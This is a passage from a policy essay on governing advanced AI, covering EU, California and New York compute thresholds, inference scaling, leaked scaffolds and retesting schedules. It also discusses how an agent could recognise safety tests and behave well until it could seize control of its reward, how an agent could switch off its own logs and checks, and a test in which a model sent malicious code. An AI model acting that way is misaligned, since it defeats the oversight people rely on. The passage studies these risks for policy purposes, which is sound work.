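Current safety methods would help least in this case, because most of them rely on a model that uses language. The main research problem would be how to give values to a system that had never imitated people. Developers might train it to predict people's judgements before letting it act. They might also keep it uncertain about what people want so that it has a reason to accept correction, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell has long advocated.

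Older experiments on small agents, such as the boat race, would become more relevant. The attacks on KataGo would too, since searching for an opponent that beats a system doesn't require the system to use language. Self-play without human data has so far produced only small networks and game players, so this case deserves less effort now than the other two. It still deserves some, because replacements for today's methods would take years to develop.

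| Source of the decisive gains | Research that gains value | Research that loses value | Rules that matter most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolds | Tests of whole agents; monitors; readable messages | Reward design; forecasts from training computation | Duties for people who build and run agents |
| RL on language models | Rewards and training environments; comparisons of saved versions; interpretability | Safety through prompts alone | Oversight of training and of unreleased models |
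| Self-play without human data | Giving values to a learner that never imitated people; interpretability without language | Monitoring of written reasoning | Limits on training and on access to the outside world |

### What the EU's compute threshold counts

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and, separately, general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). An agent built on a general-purpose model to screen job applicants could therefore fall under the rules for systems, while whether the duties for the most capable models apply depends on the model inside it.

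By default, the EU treats a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

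The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a formula for estimating the training computation of some language models:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*.

*C* is the number of operations, *P* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold.

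The annex on what to count does not mention RL, but its general rules cover most of the computation RL uses. Developers must count all computation that directly updates the weights. They must also count the computation used to generate private training data, even data they later discard, which presumably includes a model's failed attempts at problems.

Suppose the model in this example then generates 1.5 trillion tokens of attempts and trains on all of them. Generating a token takes about a third as much computation as training on it, so generating the attempts adds 3 × 10²³ operations and training on them adds 9 × 10²³. The total is 1.02 × 10²⁵, so RL has taken the model over the threshold.

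Some exclusions could matter for self-play and distillation. Developers need not count the compute used to train auxiliary models, such as reward models. This exclusion might cover a separate question-setting model like the one in R-Zero, although the compute used to generate its questions would still count. Developers also need not count the compute used to train a larger model from which a smaller one learns. A company could use 10²⁶ operations to train a model for internal use and then distil it into a product that stays below 10²⁵, even after counting the compute used to generate the larger model's answers for it.

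The Commission's guidelines are less suited to a system that learns without human data. They suggest treating a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. They give a chess or video-game model trained with 10²⁴ operations as an example of a model outside the rules. Excluding AlphaZero makes sense, but a much more general self-taught system that didn't use language would fail the same test. The guidelines allow an exception if such a system can competently do a wide range of tasks, so regulators could still include it once they recognised how general it was.

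### Why the threshold misses scaffolds and inference

The EU count covers computation that improves a model before deployment. None of the computation that OpenAI's team of agents used on the Navier–Stokes equations would count towards the threshold unless OpenAI later trained a model on the results.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ operations that might perform like one trained with 10²⁷ if it used 10,000 times more inference. He cites estimates that ten times more inference is worth three to ten times more pretraining, but the gains often level off once inference has grown a few hundredfold or a few thousandfold. The models with the most training can also use more inference, so they will probably remain the most capable. For both reasons, Ord thinks thresholds are still useful.

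One fix he proposes is adding a lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ operations, for models that developers have trained to use a lot of inference. This would catch more of the relevant models but make it harder to tell which ones the rules cover. Another proposed fix is to regulate models by what they can do when testers give them a large inference budget. The Commission already has the power to designate a model below the existing threshold if its capabilities or impact are great enough. The criteria in the Act's Annex XIII include the model's autonomy and the tools it can use, so regulators could take scaffolds into account.

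The threshold may also be too low for its original purpose. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed it within months and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that includes a review among the Commission's priorities for the year. Raising the threshold would spare weaker models from the strictest rules, but it would also exempt more models that a good scaffold could make dangerous.

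### How inference changes what governments can see

Ord distinguishes between inference that customers pay for and inference that developers use to train the next model. If most inference goes to customers, the first powerful systems will have a smaller immediate effect. A company that needs 100 times more inference for each copy of a model can run only 1% as many copies on the same chips. The first system to match human workers might even cost more than they do, which would give researchers and officials time to study it before it became common.

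Governments would also find computation harder to track, because inference can be spread across several data centres. Ord expects export controls on chips and checks on cloud customers to become less effective. A rule requiring companies to report very large inference runs would also be hard to enforce, since a customer could split the work between several providers.

Ord worries that if developers use inference mainly to train new models, abilities could grow quickly without anyone outside the company knowing. The AI Act's main duties apply only once a model is on the EU market. He therefore suggests that companies be required to disclose what their best systems can do and how they plan to improve them in the near term, and he sees a case for regulating companies as well as individual models. An internal research version of Claude proved VP ≠ VNP, so models can already do historic work before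 the public can use them.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Unlike the EU's annex, it explicitly includes RL in the computation that developers must count, along with fine-tuning and other substantial changes to an earlier model. Its strictest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from using models internally.

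SB 53 covers models and their developers, with no separate category for agents. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escapes its developer's control, so a company's plan should cover what the model could do in a scaffold. But a startup that builds an agent around another company's model is not a "frontier developer" under the law unless it has also trained a frontier model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also places its duties on frontier model developers.

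If the decisive gains come from scaffolds, both laws could therefore fail to cover the company responsible for those gains. The simplest fix would be to impose some duties on anyone who runs a sufficiently capable agent. But a scaffold can be 100 lines of code, so the rule would need a good test of capability to avoid covering thousands of hobbyists and small firms.

### Released weights and leaked scaffolds

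A developer that releases a model's weights can't take them back, and anyone can later put the model in a better scaffold. Tests before release should therefore allow for the gains that better scaffolds could bring. For example, a company might decide that a model is too dangerous to release if it completes at least 50% of a set of cyberattack tasks. If better scaffolds have sometimes raised similar models' scores by 20 points, the company should treat a score of 35% as too high.

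According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. The RL behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero used far less than that, so another company could make a similar change to released weights without reaching the limit. Adding a scaffold wouldn't reach it either, because it uses no training computation.

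Ord thinks heavy use of inference would somewhat reduce both the benefits and the risks of released weights, because users would still have to pay to run them. Stolen weights would also be worth less to a thief hoping to offer a competing service. These running costs are less of a safeguard against crimes that need only a few good answers. Someone designing a biological weapon could spend thousands of times the usual amount on a handful of questions, whereas a fraudster targeting millions of people could not spend that much on each one.

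Scaffolds need protection too. Gundlach and colleagues point out that the software behind Claude Code leaked by accident in March 2026, and argue that such leaks might matter as much as stolen model weights. A leak is less dangerous if the scaffold and its model work well only together, because a thief then needs both. A leaked scaffold that improves every model could help many people at once. Developers can reduce the risk by making a scaffold rely on services that only they provide.

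METR's finding that Claude Code did no better than a plain loop suggests that this leak revealed little about how to make agents more capable. Leaking a scaffold that made a specialised task 100 times cheaper would be more serious. Tampering is also a risk, because an intruder who can edit a scaffold, or an agent that can edit its own, could switch off the logs and checks that people rely on. SB 53 requires companies to describe how they secure unreleased weights, but not how they secure scaffolds.

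### When to test again

The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after its main pretraining run begins as part of the same model's lifecycle. Developers of models with systemic risk must keep assessing the model throughout that lifecycle, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. These rules suit RL well because they cover any RL training done after pretraining begins.

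Scaffolds are harder to regulate because companies can update them weekly, while a full evaluation takes far longer. SB 53 requires a new public report when a company releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. A new scaffold leaves the weights unchanged, so it probably wouldn't trigger a report. A workable policy would require a new evaluation after further RL, when an agent gets much more inference compute or access to riskier tools, and when a public scaffold clearly outperforms those used in the last evaluation. Regular evaluations, perhaps every six months, would catch gradual improvements that meet none of these conditions.

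### Two proposals to avoid trained agents

Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Russell, proposed a much stronger rule for the RL route in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science* in 2024. It concerns "long-term planning agents", which choose actions by how well they serve a goal over a long period. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent trained to maximise long-term reward has a reason to secure control of that reward and to stop people from interfering.
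2. A capable enough agent could recognise a safety test and behave well until it had a real opportunity to take control.
3. A test that offered a real opportunity would itself be dangerous, so testing cannot establish that such an agent is safe.
4. Governments should therefore forbid developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and control the resources needed to build them.

The second step looks more plausible now that models often say so when they think someone is testing them. The experiments on o3 are some evidence against giving up on tests, because they revealed a motive that ordinary tests could miss. But o3 was much weaker than the agents the proposal is about.

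Deciding what to ban would be difficult. Developers now use RL to train language models on tasks that take hours, and banning those models would stop most of the field's current work. A ban only on agents that plan over months might come too late, since skills learned on shorter tasks could carry over to longer ones. A ban in one country could also move the work elsewhere. The EU, California and New York laws contain no such ban.

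As an alternative to building agents, Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals. One part would generate theories about the world, and another would use them to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. The Scientist AI could also check the plans of less trustworthy agents. If an agent wanted to delete a hospital's old records, for example, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of serious harm and block the action if it was too high. Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to develop the idea.

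The history of scaffolds suggests that the Scientist AI could be turned into an agent, even though it is designed not to be one. Software could repeatedly ask it which action would be most likely to achieve a goal, carry out the answer and report the result. Its owners would therefore have to control who could use it and how. The Scientist AI would also have to predict the effects of plans made by agents that might be more capable than it is. If it were less useful than ordinary agents, companies would have little reason to adopt it without regulation.

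### Measures that help in every case

Limits on what an agent can access are useful however it was developed. In the UK test, Claude Mythos 5 could send malicious code to a real project because it had internet access. Testers can give agents a copy of the internet or a short list of permitted sites, and companies can require a person's approval before an agent spends money or changes important files. These controls should run outside the agent's scaffold so that the agent can't edit them. They become weaker as agents get better at finding security flaws, but they don't depend on anyone understanding the agent's values.

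Governments could also require large developers to report what their unreleased systems can do, as Ord suggests. These reports would reveal sudden progress from scaffolds, RL or self-play, although companies would need a confidential way to share details that might help competitors. Officials could keep training computation as an easy first filter and add tests of the most capable complete system that specify its scaffold and inference budget.

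Incident reports are useful for the same reason, provided they record the model version, scaffold, tools and permissions involved. If developers also keep earlier versions of their models, investigators can rerun a dangerous episode with an older version or a different scaffold and find out which change made it possible.
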